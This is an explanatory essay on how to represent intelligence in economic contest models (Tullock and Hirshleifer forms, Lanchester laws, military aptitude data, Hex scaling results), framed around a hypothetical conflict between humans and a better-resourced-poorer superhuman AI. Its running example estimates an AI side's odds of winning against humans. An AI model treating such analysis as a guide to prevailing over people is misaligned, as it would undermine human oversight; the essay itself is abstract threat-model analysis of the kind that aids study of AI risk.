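# How to model intelligence in a contest: effort multiplier, noise reduction, decisiveness or better allocation

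## What a contest success function is, and why it has no place for intelligence

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover, each trying to win a prize that only one of them can have. Examples include wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, lobbying and sport. Economists model contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of all sides into each side's probability of winning. "Effort", written e, is whatever a side puts in, such as money, time, troops, labour or computing power.

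*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a survey of the field, compares contest success functions with production functions, which relate a firm's inputs to its output. The output of a contest success function is a probability of winning instead of a quantity of goods. Its inputs also work against each other, because more effort by one side raises that side's chance and lowers its rival's.

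None of the standard formulas has a term for intelligence, the ability to find and choose good actions. This matters little when the people running two competing firms or armies have similar ability. It matters more in a contest between humans and a superhuman AI, where the AI may have far fewer resources but far better judgement. Anyone using the formulas for that case has to decide where to include intelligence, and the predictions depend on that choice.

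### The ratio form

The most common formula comes from Tullock (2008), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a chapter that first appeared in 1980. Rent-seeking is spending on winning a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of on producing something. Many economists assumed that rivals would between them spend the full value of the privilege on the fight for it. Tullock argued that they need not. For two sides, the formula is:

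p1 = e1^m / (e1^m + e2^m)

Here p1 is the first side's probability of winning. Equivalently, that side's odds (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) equal (e1/e2)^m, which is why this is called the "ratio form".

The exponent m sets how decisive the contest is. Suppose one side puts in twice as much effort as the other. At m = 0 effort makes no difference, because any positive number to the power zero is one, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. At m = 1 each side's chance equals its share of the total effort, so the side with more effort wins 67% of the time. At m = 2 the odds are the square of the effort ratio, four to one, and that side wins 80% of the time. As m grows without limit, its chance of winning approaches 100%. Economists call the limiting case an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays their bid.

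The exponent m also determines how much an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning. When m is 1 or less, each unit adds less than the one before. When m is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before at first, and less later. With m = 2, the change happens when the side's chance of winning reaches one in four.

Azrieli and Chambers (2024) write in *Success functions in large contests* that Tullock's formula and its generalisations are by far the most popular for contests with a finite number of players. Jia and colleagues suspect this is largely because of a convenient property, that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. Ten soldiers against a hundred have the same chance as a thousand against ten thousand. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) relies on this property in a model of combat and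 calls the exponent the "technology parameter". *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends the m = 1 version for market competition and investment in cybersecurity, where a side that spends less still gets part of the reward. In such uses p1 is a share of the prize rather than the chance of winning all of it.

Theorists also choose m partly for convenience. They often keep it at 1 or below because they can then be sure of finding a pair of spending decisions that neither side would want to change. The frequent use of m = 1 in the literature is therefore poor evidence that real contests have an exponent of 1.

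### The difference form

In the ratio form a side that spends nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent spends anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic. Nations sometimes surrender without a fight and keep something, because even an unopposed victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. He proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the efforts:

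p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (e2 − e1)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k has the same role as m did before. A side that makes no effort now still has some chance of winning, or some share of the prize.

Hirshleifer had two more reasons for preferring the difference form. First, in military experience a force gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form is likewise steepest where efforts are equal, while the ratio form is always steepest at some point short of equality. Second, peace never lasts under the ratio form, because if both sides spend nothing, either can raise its share from half the prize to all of it by spending a penny. Under the difference form, a penny buys only a tiny advantage. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither gains by spending first, and each keeps 50. When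 he raised the prize's value to 400 for one side only, that side spent about 66 and the other spent nothing, keeping a 6.7% share.

He expected the ratio form to suit a near-ideal battle, with open ground, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He thought refuges, poor information and a tired victor would favour the difference form. He judged both by plausibility and did not fit either formula to data.

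If an AI has a given fraction of its opponent's resources, its chance of winning under the difference form depends on the units used to measure those resources. With k held at 0.04, a side with 1 unit against 10 wins 41% of the time, but a side with 10 units against 100 wins 2.7% of the time. The ratio form is therefore easier to use for questions about proportions.

### Performance and luck

Both formulas produce a probability without any account of where the uncertainty comes from. In the usual account, each side's performance combines its effort with a random draw, called noise, and the side with the higher performance wins. Because of the noise, the weaker side sometimes wins.

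Suppose luck multiplies effort, so that performance equals e times a random number. Hirshleifer and Riley showed in 1992, as Jia and colleagues report, that if the random numbers follow an exponential distribution, the chances of winning take the ratio form with m = 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a game that leads to the same formula without calculus. Two teams score at random moments, each at its own average rate, and the first to score wins. If one team scores ten times as often as the other, then whenever the first goal comes, it is ten times as likely to be that team's, so that team's chance of winning is 10/11.

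Other values of m need a different distribution of luck. The step is clearest in logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition:

ln(performance) = ln(e) + luck

If luck in this equation follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the equation gives the ratio form, and the standard deviation of luck is about 1.28/m. A typical swing of luck then changes a side's performance by a factor of about 3.6 when m = 1 and about 1.9 when m = 2. Because a higher exponent means a narrower spread of luck, Hao Jia, the survey's first author, reads the exponent as a measure of the contest's noise.

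*Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) makes the same link in the opposite direction, starting with effort plus Gumbel noise and taking exponentials to reach Tullock's formula. Without the exponential step, effort plus Gumbel noise gives Hirshleifer's difference form. The two forms therefore differ in whether luck multiplies effort or adds to it. Normally distributed noise gives a third formula, the probit, but Hamilton and colleagues note that models with normal and Gumbel noise usually fit data about equally well.

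### Where intelligence could enter

Intelligence can enter the performance model in several ways. One is to multiply effort by a number, so that a unit of effort by the cleverer side counts for more. Hirshleifer remarked that one could adjust each side's resources by an "effectiveness coefficient", but added that "this straightforward generalization will be omitted here". One of his footnotes touches on evidence for such a coefficient, citing T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose curves turn slightly away from the point of equal forces. Dupuy attributed this shift to the superior effectiveness of German units. Later theorists wrote the coefficient into the ratio form as a weight on each side's effort.

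Intelligence could also enter earlier, in how a side turns inputs into effort. Jia and colleagues observe that military capacity on the battlefield is produced from labour and arms, and that a sports team's effort depends on its coaches and managers as well as its players. They assume that a production function turns such inputs into effort, but keep those functions "in the background" because they study what happens once the efforts are fixed. Much of what people ordinarily call strategy, such as deciding what to buy, whom to hire and where to send the troops, is part of turning inputs into effort.

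The unit used to measure effort therefore matters. Effort measured in dollars leaves out all of a side's skill, so the modeller must add skill elsewhere. But if e measures fighting capacity on the day, it already includes the skill that went into building that capacity, and adding a separate term for that skill would count it twice.

Intelligence could also change the effect of luck. A careful side might make fewer blunders, so that its own performance varies less from one occasion to the next. Or intelligence might reduce the effect of luck for everyone, which amounts to a higher m. The ratio form can represent only the second possibility, because its derivation assumes that both sides draw their luck from the same distribution, and the same exponent applies to both. A contest between a steady player and an erratic one therefore needs a different formula. Intelligence also cannot remove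 all randomness. For example, it may be impossible for anyone to predict or control the weather on the day of a battle.

### Log-odds and Elo ratings

A multiplier is the easiest of these changes to write down. Let a be the number by which intelligence scales the first side's effort relative to its opponent's, so that its effective effort is a × e1. The odds become (a × e1/e2)^m. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero for an even contest, positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog. Taking logarithms gives:

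log-odds = m × [ln a + ln(e1/e2)]

Intelligence and resources now stand side by side as two terms in a sum, and the exponent scales them both.

Chess players use this equation under another name. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of beating an opponent is that player's strength divided by the sum of the two. This is Tullock's formula with "strength" in the place of e^m. The Elo rating, the standard measure of skill in chess, puts strength on a logarithmic scale:

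odds = 10^(rating gap/400)

A player 100 Elo points ahead should score about 64%, a player 200 points ahead about 76%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) explains that Arpad Elo assumed normally distributed performance in the 1950s, but most modern versions of his system use the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula's scale of 400 points is a convention. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) notes that the world chess federation uses 400 and the world football federation uses 600.

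AI researchers have adopted the scale. In *ArtifactArena* (2026), language models design robots and write the programs that control them, and the robots try to push one another off a simulated platform. *ArtifactArena* rates the robots from their match results, and a 400-point gap again means odds of ten to one.

Economists use the formula to predict a contest's result from effort measured beforehand, whereas rating systems use it to infer strength from results, without identifying what that strength consists of. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, apart from the advantage of the first move, so ln(e1/e2) is roughly zero and the intelligence term accounts for nearly all of the rating gap. The robots in *ArtifactArena* likewise all face the same limits on size and mass. Such ratings describe skill when resources are roughly equal, but the harder question about superhuman AI involves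 very unequal resources.

### The ten-to-one example

Suppose an AI side has 1 unit of resources, such as money, troops or computing power, and its opponent has 10. Each side commits everything to a single contest with one winner. Contest theorists usually let the sides choose how much to commit, but here the amounts are fixed so that any change in the AI side's chance of winning comes from intelligence rather than the amount committed.

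Set m = 1 and give the AI side no advantage in intelligence, so that a = 1. Then:

p1 = 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11

The AI side wins one time in eleven, or 9.1% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.30 and an Elo deficit of 400 points. With m = 2, it would win one time in 101 and have a deficit of 800 points. The 9.1% is a baseline for comparing the different places intelligence might enter the model, not an estimate of how a real conflict on these terms would end.

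## Intelligence as a multiplier on effort

The most direct way to raise the AI side's 9.1% chance is to make each unit of its resources count for more. If the AI side uses its money, troops or computing power ten times as well as its opponent, its 1 unit counts as 10, the two sides have equal effective effort, and each wins half the time. The formula uses only the size of this multiplier, which could have several causes. For example, a cleverer side might look through more ideas before acting.

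### Inside or outside the exponent

Theorists can attach the number to the ratio form in two places. A multiplier, as before, goes inside the exponent:

odds = (a × e1/e2)^m

A weight, written α, goes outside it:

odds = α × (e1/e2)^m

Jia and colleagues present the version with weights as a convenient way to describe unequal sides. Written out in full, this "weighted ratio form" is:

p1 = α1 × e1^m / (α1 × e1^m + α2 × e2^m)

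Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so α in the shorter formula is α1/α2. Economists have used variants of this form for lawsuits and political campaigns. In a lawsuit, the larger weight might belong to the side telling the truth, which finds it easier to turn money into a convincing case, or to a side that the judge happens to favour.

In a single contest with a known exponent, the two versions are interchangeable, because a multiplier of a has the same effect as a weight of α = a^m. At m = 2, for example, a multiplier of 10 is equivalent to a weight of 100. The versions differ when the same side enters contests with different exponents. With equal efforts, a multiplier of 10 gives odds of ten to one at m = 1, a hundred to one at m = 2, and no advantage at m = 0, where the contest is a lottery. A weight of 10 gives odds of ten to one in all three cases.

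A weight therefore suits a biased judge, whose preference affects the outcome even when the parties' efforts have little or no effect. A multiplier better describes skill in using resources, since that skill should make no difference when resources don't affect the outcome.

An estimated weight may also reflect the rules of the contest more than the contestants' ability. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Kofi Nti in which the organiser sets the weights to get as much effort as possible from the contestants. The organiser does best by giving the larger weight to the contestant who has less to gain from winning, because a closer contest makes both try harder.

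### What the axioms allow

Some theorists derive contest success functions from axioms, which are general properties that a contest ought to have. Stergios Skaperdas derived the plain ratio form this way in 1996. One of his axioms was anonymity, which requires that if two contestants swap efforts, they also swap chances of winning. Two contestants who make equal efforts therefore have equal chances, even if one is more skilled.

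Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, dropped anonymity and asked what remained. As Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates their theorem, it uses three properties:

- More effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning.
- If one contestant stops making any effort, the others take over its chance of winning in proportion to their own.
- Multiplying every contestant's effort by the same number changes nobody's chance.

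The weighted ratio form is the only formula with all three properties. Each contestant may have its own weight, but all of them must share one exponent. If one contestant had an exponent of 1 and another an exponent of 2, doubling everyone's effort would double the first contestant's term in the formula and quadruple the second's. Their relative chances would change, which would violate the third property. Any model that gives the cleverer side a higher exponent than its opponent therefore lacks that property.

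The theorem covers contests with three or more contestants. Yu notes that Pavlo Blavatskyy found counterexamples when there are only two. For a war between two sides, the axioms therefore make the weighted form a natural choice but do not rule out every alternative. They also give no basis for choosing between a multiplier and a weight, because for any fixed m each can be rewritten as the other.

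### The ten-to-one example with a multiplier

With 1 unit of resources against 10, the AI side's odds are (a/10)^m. Its chances of winning are:

| Multiplier a | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

A multiplier of 10 gives even odds whatever the exponent m is, because the ratio of the two sides' effective effort is then one, and one raised to any power is one. A higher m increases the advantage of whichever side has more effective effort, so it hurts the AI side when its multiplier is below 10 and helps it when the multiplier is above 10. Each tenfold increase in the multiplier adds 400 × m points to the AI side's Elo rating.

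If intelligence is a weight, the break-even point does depend on the exponent. The AI side needs a weight of 10 at m = 1 and 100 at m = 2.

If intelligence multiplies effort, enough of it can make up for any shortage of resources except a total one. A side with a thousandth of its opponent's resources, for example, needs a multiplier of 1,000 for an even contest. A side with no resources is certain to lose whatever its multiplier a, because a × 0 = 0.

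An AI will always have some resources, since it needs computers to run on, but it may have none of the particular resource a contest depends on. If only troops can win and the AI side has none, a talent for commanding troops is useless until the AI side has hired, persuaded or built some.

### Head starts

A head start removes the certain defeat at zero. It is a fixed amount that a side has whatever it spends. Yu's formula adds one to the weighted form, so that each contestant's term becomes b + α × e^m. (Here b comes in after the exponent; at m = 1 this is the same as adding b/α units of effort.)

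Yu gives an example with three contestants whose efforts are 2, 1 and 0. Each has a head start of 1, m is 1, and the weights are equal. Their terms are 3, 2 and 1, so their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and, for the contestant that makes no effort, 1/6.

The axioms of Riis and Clark exclude this result, because under them a contestant that makes no effort might as well be absent. Yu drops that requirement and relaxes the third property. In Yu's version, scaling up all efforts by the same factor may change the contestants' chances, but it must not change the relative size of the effects that any two contestants' efforts have on each other's chances. If all three contestants in the example double their efforts, the idle one's chance falls from one sixth to one ninth.

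A head start and a multiplier therefore help in opposite circumstances. Suppose the AI side has no resources but a head start of 10, with m = 1 and equal weights. It has an even chance against an opponent with 10 units, but only a 10/110, or 9.1%, chance against one with 100. A multiplier does nothing for a side with no resources, but its effect doesn't shrink as the contest grows.

Prior knowledge of a flaw in the enemy's computer systems might work like a head start if exploiting the flaw took almost no effort, but it would act as a multiplier if it made each later attack more effective. Yu reports René Kirkegaard's complaint that theorists had mostly added head starts to the formula without deriving them from any account of noisy performance. Yu's axioms make the formula less arbitrary but do not supply such an account. Someone who argues that an AI could win from nothing therefore has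 to explain where its head start comes from.

### The same thing as cheaper effort

So far the amount each side commits has been fixed. When the sides choose how much to spend, and every unit of effort costs the same, a multiplier is equivalent to a discount. If one unit of effort costs 1, the AI side pays 1/a for each unit of effective effort, so a multiplier of 10 equals a 90% discount.

Suppose that both sides value the prize at V. In the ratio form, a small increase in a side's spending raises its chance of winning at a rate of m × p1 × p2 divided by what that side already spends. Each side goes on spending until the next unit brings in only what it costs:

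m × p1 × p2 × V / e1 = 1

m × p1 × p2 × V / e2 = 1

The two equations differ only in e1 and e2, so both sides exert equal effort. The efforts cancel in the ratio, so the odds are a^m.

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, two equally able sides each spend 25. If one side has a multiplier of 10, each spends only about 8.3, and the cleverer side wins 91% of the time. The weaker side cuts back because spending adds so little to its chance of winning, and the cleverer side can then cut back too.

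The result holds only if both sides have enough money and the exponent m is fairly low. With a multiplier of 10, it fails once m exceeds about 1.08, because the weaker side would then do better to spend nothing. In the ten-to-one example, the AI side has only 1 unit, so it cannot spend 8.3. With the same multiplier, a prize worth 100 and m equal to 1, both sides would want to spend everything they have, and the contest is even, as it was when the amounts were fixed.

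### Lanchester's laws of combat

Military theorists have a way of trading quality against numbers. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in a series of articles in 1914 and later in a book, *Aircraft in Warfare* (Taylor, 1985, *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*). Lanchester wanted to know how a force's strength depends on its numbers, n, and the effectiveness of each fighter, c.

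Suppose first that every fighter can aim at any enemy, as with rifles on open ground. The first side then loses c2 × n2 fighters per minute, and the second loses c1 × n1. Lanchester called two forces equally strong when both lose the same proportion of their fighters, which happens when:

c2 × n2 / n1 = c1 × n1 / n2

Multiplying both sides by n1 × n2 gives c1 × n1² = c2 × n2². This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, as Thayer Watkins explains in his account of the derivation.

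Now suppose that the fighters meet in single combat, so extra men have to wait their turn, or that artillery fires blindly into an area, where a shell is more likely to hit someone if the area is crowded. With artillery, the first side loses c2 × n1 × n2 fighters per minute. Equal proportional losses then require c1 × n1 = c2 × n2. Single combat leads to the same condition, known as the linear law. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

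The Strategist's *Geek of the week* illustrates the linear law with an army that attacks an equally well-armed army half its size. The larger army loses half its strength in destroying the smaller one. Under the square law it would lose only about 13%, because √(2² − 1²) ≈ 1.73 of its original 2 units of strength would survive.

To match an opponent with ten times its numbers, a side therefore needs fighters ten times as effective under the linear law and a hundred times as effective under the square law. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) adds that an exact match is not enough to hold off a larger army, because two exactly matched armies destroy each other. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that under the square law, the larger side can make up for a lack of skill with a modest increase in numbers.

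The hundredfold requirement is consistent with the earlier result that a multiplier of 10 always gives even odds, because c measures how fast a fighter kills, while a measures how many ordinary fighters one is worth. Under the square law, a is the square root of c. Lanchester imagined a machine gunner with the effectiveness of sixteen riflemen, who under his law replaces only four of them. Written as a contest success function, the square law has killing rate as a weight outside an exponent of 2. A modeller has to know which of the two quantities a measured advantage is before putting it into the formula.

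Lanchester's equations leave out chance, so the stronger side always wins. They give the break-even point but not the odds on either side of it. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds chance. It also describes a family of models in which the square law holds for small forces and gives way to the linear law for large ones, as fighting shifts from all-against-all to one-against-one. If both sides face the same limit on how many can fight at once, the larger force reaches it first. The smaller side then needs an advantage in killing rate of between 10 and 100 times.

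The two sides can fight under different laws. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes Seymour Deitchman's model of an ambush, in which the defenders aim at their targets while the attackers can only fire into an area.

Real battles also depart from the square law even where it should fit well. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* finds, from data on several air campaigns, that air combat does not follow the law. The data instead show a difference between attack and defence, and an outnumbered defender does better to disperse its aircraft than to mass them. The hundredfold figure is therefore a result for one idealised kind of fighting, which an outnumbered side would avoid if it could.

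### Measured multipliers

The closest thing to a direct measurement of a comes from the US armed forces, which give recruits the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an aptitude test. Scores are percentiles, grouped into categories from I at the top to IV, the lowest that the Army accepts in significant numbers. Category III has an upper half, IIIA, and a lower half, IIIB. In the 1980s several teams compared these scores with performance on military tasks.

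Barry Scribner and three colleagues published a study of tank crews, *Are Smart Tankers Better?*, in 1986. They used firing scores from a training course held in the first half of 1984. Jennifer Kavanagh, who reviewed this literature in 2005 for RAND, an American research organisation, gives the sample size as 1,131. The researchers related the logarithm of each crew's score to the logarithms of the gunner's and commander's aptitude scores, while controlling for experience, education, race and type of tank. The coefficient was 0.205 for the gunner and 0.149 for the commander. Tripling the gunner's percentile, from 20 to 60, therefore raises the crew's score by about 25%, and tripling the commander's raises it by about 18%. (Kavanagh's text gives 34% and 20%, which do not follow from the coefficients she prints.)

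The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published the team's predictions for different crews in *Quality Soldiers* (1986). On the older M-60 tank, a crew whose gunner and commander were both in category I would score 76% more kills than one with both in category IV. On the newer M-1, the predicted difference was only 20%.

Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, tested operators of Patriot anti-aircraft missiles in simulated air battles. Their sample was 315 soldiers, of whom 218 were serving in units and 97 had just finished training. Moving up one aptitude category improved results by at least as much as a year of experience. Comparing category I with category IV in both studies gives:

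| Study and outcome | Category I | Category IV | Ratio in favour of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribner and colleagues: kills, M-60 tank | 10.2 | 5.8 | 1.76 |
| Scribner and colleagues: kills, M-1 tank | 12.8 | 10.7 | 1.20 |
| Orvis and colleagues: aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 42 | 1.26 |
| Orvis and colleagues: missiles used for ten correct kills | 20 | 24 | 1.20 |

The multipliers are thus between about 1.2 and 1.8 across most of the range of ability that the Army recruits. With equal forces and m = 1, a side with a multiplier of 1.76 wins 64% of contests. But these are mostly differences in killing rate, so they shrink further under the square law. One M-60 with the best crew would be worth only about 1.3 M-60s with the worst.

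Kavanagh's review also reports scores out of 100 for the Patriot operators, and these show a much wider gap, 68 against 26 for surviving the battle. The scores probably show how an operator ranked among the others, because Orvis and colleagues had put their outcomes on a common scale to compare different scenarios. If so, the scores are not chances of survival.

Pass-or-fail tasks produce larger effects. In *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992) asked teams of three to get a communications system working within a time limit. Among teams from regular units, the predicted chance of success was 89% for an average score in category I and 29% for one in category IV, which is a 20-fold difference in the odds.

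The log-odds contain only the product m × ln a, so that factor of 20 could come from a multiplier of 20 with m = 1, or from a multiplier of 1.76 (the figure for the M-60) with m a little above 5. A task with a strict pass mark can turn a modest difference in ability into a large difference in success.

### How far the measurements extend

None of these figures is near the multiplier of 10 that the AI side needs, and the equations behind them cannot be extrapolated that far. Under Scribner's coefficients, both men's scores would have to rise by a factor of about 660 to multiply an M-60 crew's kills by 10. A crew at the 50th percentile would have to reach a percentile of around 33,000, on a scale that stops at 99. Percentiles rank people against other people, so they cannot measure how far an AI is above the best of them.

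The soldiers also had little freedom to use their intelligence, because they operated equipment that other people had designed in exercises that other people had planned. The comparison between the tanks suggests how much of the effect of intelligence the exercises miss. In the predictions published by the CBO, moving the weakest crew (a gunner and commander from category IV) from the old M-60 to the new M-1 multiplies its kills by 1.84. Keeping the M-60 and replacing the crew with the strongest one (two men from category I) raises kills by slightly less. Some of the gain from the new tank comes from its designers' intelligence and some from money.

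The M-1 also narrowed the gap between crews, so a multiplier measured on one machine does not carry over to the next. The multiplier is not fixed for a given person either. The CBO describes earlier tests in which low scorers learned the same job skills more slowly but had mostly caught up after five years of service. Among armour crewmen with more than five years in the job, those in the top two aptitude categories scored slightly lower than the rest. On firing ranges, however, a crew's aptitude mattered more than its experience. In many occupations, aptitude scores explained less than a fifth of the variation between soldiers on the Army's skill tests.

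Kavanagh warned in 2005 that most of this research described the forces of the 1980s and was already out of date. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek write in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that researchers have learned little from fifty years of work on military recruitment about which personal attributes lead to superior performance. The aptitude studies support a small multiplier for people doing fixed tasks with fixed equipment, but they don't show how large the multiplier could be for an AI that could choose its own tasks and design its own equipment.

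## Intelligence as a search for better ideas

The soldiers in the aptitude studies carried out someone else's plan with someone else's equipment. Many contests depend instead on who finds the better plan, weapon or product. Economists model these contests as a search in which each side comes up with ideas of varying quality and the side with the best idea wins. This model also yields the ratio form, and it shows when an effort multiplier describes intelligence well.

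### Drawing ideas at random

Suppose the first side has n1 ideas and the second has n2. The quality of each idea is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and no two ideas are exactly equal. Each side enters its best one. All n1 + n2 ideas are equally likely to be the best overall, and n1 of them belong to the first side, so:

p1 = n1 / (n1 + n2)

This is the ratio form with m = 1 and ideas in place of effort. It holds for any distribution, whether good ideas are common or extremely rare, as long as they are equally rare for both sides. In the ten-to-one example, if each unit of resources produces one idea, the AI side has 1 idea against 10 and wins 9.1% of the time.

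Economists credit the derivation to Fullerton and McAfee's *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), which studies contests for the best piece of research. In *Microfounded Contest Design* (2020), Kirkegaard describes them as assuming that everyone's ideas are equally promising, but some contestants have more of them.

Baye and Hoppe (2003) extended the result in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. In their innovation tournament, as Jia and colleagues explain, each firm decides how many experiments to run at once, pays a fixed cost for each, and submits its best design. The firm with the most valuable design gets the patent. This is Tullock's contest with m = 1, except that firms can run only whole numbers of experiments, and the prize grows with the total number run because the winning design gets better.

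Baye and Hoppe also modelled a patent race, in which the first firm to succeed wins a fixed prize, much like a game won by the first team to score. Spending more raises a firm's chance of success at each moment. The patent race also gives the ratio form, with m no higher than 1, if the prize is not too large and the firms hardly mind waiting for it.

The exponent can differ from 1 if the number of ideas is not proportional to effort. If e units of effort produce e^m ideas, the odds are (e1/e2)^m. A laboratory that gets fewer new ideas from its second million dollars than from its first has an exponent below 1.

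The search model also explains where the luck in a contest comes from. On a suitable scale, the quality of the best of n ideas is ln n plus a random amount with a Gumbel distribution. This is the equation behind the ratio form at m = 1, with n in place of e.

### More ideas, better ideas and ideas out of reach

Intelligence could let a side think of ideas faster. If the AI side gets ten ideas from resources that would give its opponent one, it has a multiplier of exactly 10, and the ten-to-one contest is even.

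Intelligence could also make a typical idea better without changing the best possible one. Let F(x) be the chance that an ordinary idea is no better than x. The best of n ideas is no better than x only if all n are no better than x, which has a chance of F(x)^n. Suppose the cleverer side's ideas follow F^a instead of F. The best of its n ideas then follows F^(a × n), as if it had drawn a × n ordinary ideas. With a = 10, this improvement is also a multiplier of 10. Each of the side's ideas is as good as the best of ten ordinary ones, perhaps because it thinks of ten each time and keeps only the best.

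Other improvements give a multiplier that changes with the number of ideas. Suppose one side's ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in quality, and the cleverer side's are spread evenly between 50 and 100. With one idea each, the cleverer side wins 75% of the time, which is odds of three to one. With many ideas each, the odds approach two to one, because only ideas close to 100 can then win, and each of the cleverer side's ideas is twice as likely to be that good. Kirkegaard shows that, in general, n1/(n1 + n2) is only a lower bound on the winning chances of a side whose ideas are better.

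A multiplier fails altogether if intelligence gives a side ideas that its opponent could never have. Suppose that half of the AI side's ideas are better than anything its opponent could think of, while the other half are ordinary. With a single idea, the AI side's chance of winning is:

p1 = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + n2)

| Opponent's ideas | AI side has 1 ordinary idea | With a multiplier of 10 | With half its ideas out of reach |
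|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 50% |

An opponent can overcome an effort multiplier by spending more, but not ideas beyond its reach. If the AI side has even one such idea, it wins no matter how many ideas the opponent has. How many ideas the AI side has still matters when such ideas are rare. If one in ten is beyond the opponent's reach, the AI side needs 22 ideas to have a 90% chance of at least one that is.

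### The Hex experiment

The best-known evidence for the search model comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained Hex programs using AlphaZero, an algorithm that teaches a neural network a game by having it play against itself. During play, the network guides a search through possible future moves.

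Jones trained about 200 models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at intervals during training. Every pair of copies for the same board played 1,024 matches, and Jones calculated Elo ratings from the results. For each board, he found the highest rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute (the number of calculations used in training).

Between random play and perfect play, the highest rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Since 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the exponent on compute is:

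m = 500/400 = 1.25

A player with twice its opponent's training compute therefore has odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to one, and wins 70% of games. Jones rounded this to two thirds. He credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with pointing out a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This is the search model, in which a player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones suggested that Hex players might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but he thought that, on his evidence, the match could only count as a coincidence.

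The difference between 70% and two thirds is small, but it grows with the gap in compute. With a hundred times the compute, the odds of winning are 316 to one at m = 1.25 and 100 to one in the toy model. To fit the Hex results, the pool of strategies would have to grow about 18-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

Jones also checked whether the results depended on how he calculated the ratings. Elo ratings assume that players fall into a single order of strength, which is false of a game like rock-paper-scissors. He therefore re-rated every player by its games against one top player. The results were noisier but similar in form, with a slope of 600 points, which gives an exponent of 1.5, further from the toy model.

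Training compute is also an odd measure of how many ideas a player considers. All the players in the main experiment searched equally far ahead during a game, and the extra compute had improved them beforehand, in training. In a separate test on the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search during play and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. Combined with the 500-point slope, this implies roughly 425 points for each tenfold increase in search, or an exponent of about 1.1. The toy model therefore fits search during play better than training.

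The pattern did not hold at either end of the compute range. With very little compute, the models played at random, and slightly more compute did not help. With enough compute, they matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so more compute could not improve their play. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. On Jones's fitted curves, random and perfect play are about 240 Elo points apart on the 3×3 board and about 1,860 apart on the 9×9 board. A small game therefore leaves little room for a better player to show its advantage.

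### Other games

Jones wanted to know whether other games would show the same behaviour. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up tokens. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until play was nearly perfect. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, less than half the exponent for Hex. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or the design of the networks.

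Zheng, Lyle and colleagues studied two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They turned the games into contests by giving two trained programs the same levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. This is close to the search model, because the two sides never interact and the better performance wins. Ratings again rose steadily with compute, and they could predict ratings for up to a hundred times more compute than they had used to fit the trend.

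| Game | Source | Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute | Exponent m | Wins with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Toy model | Jones | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |

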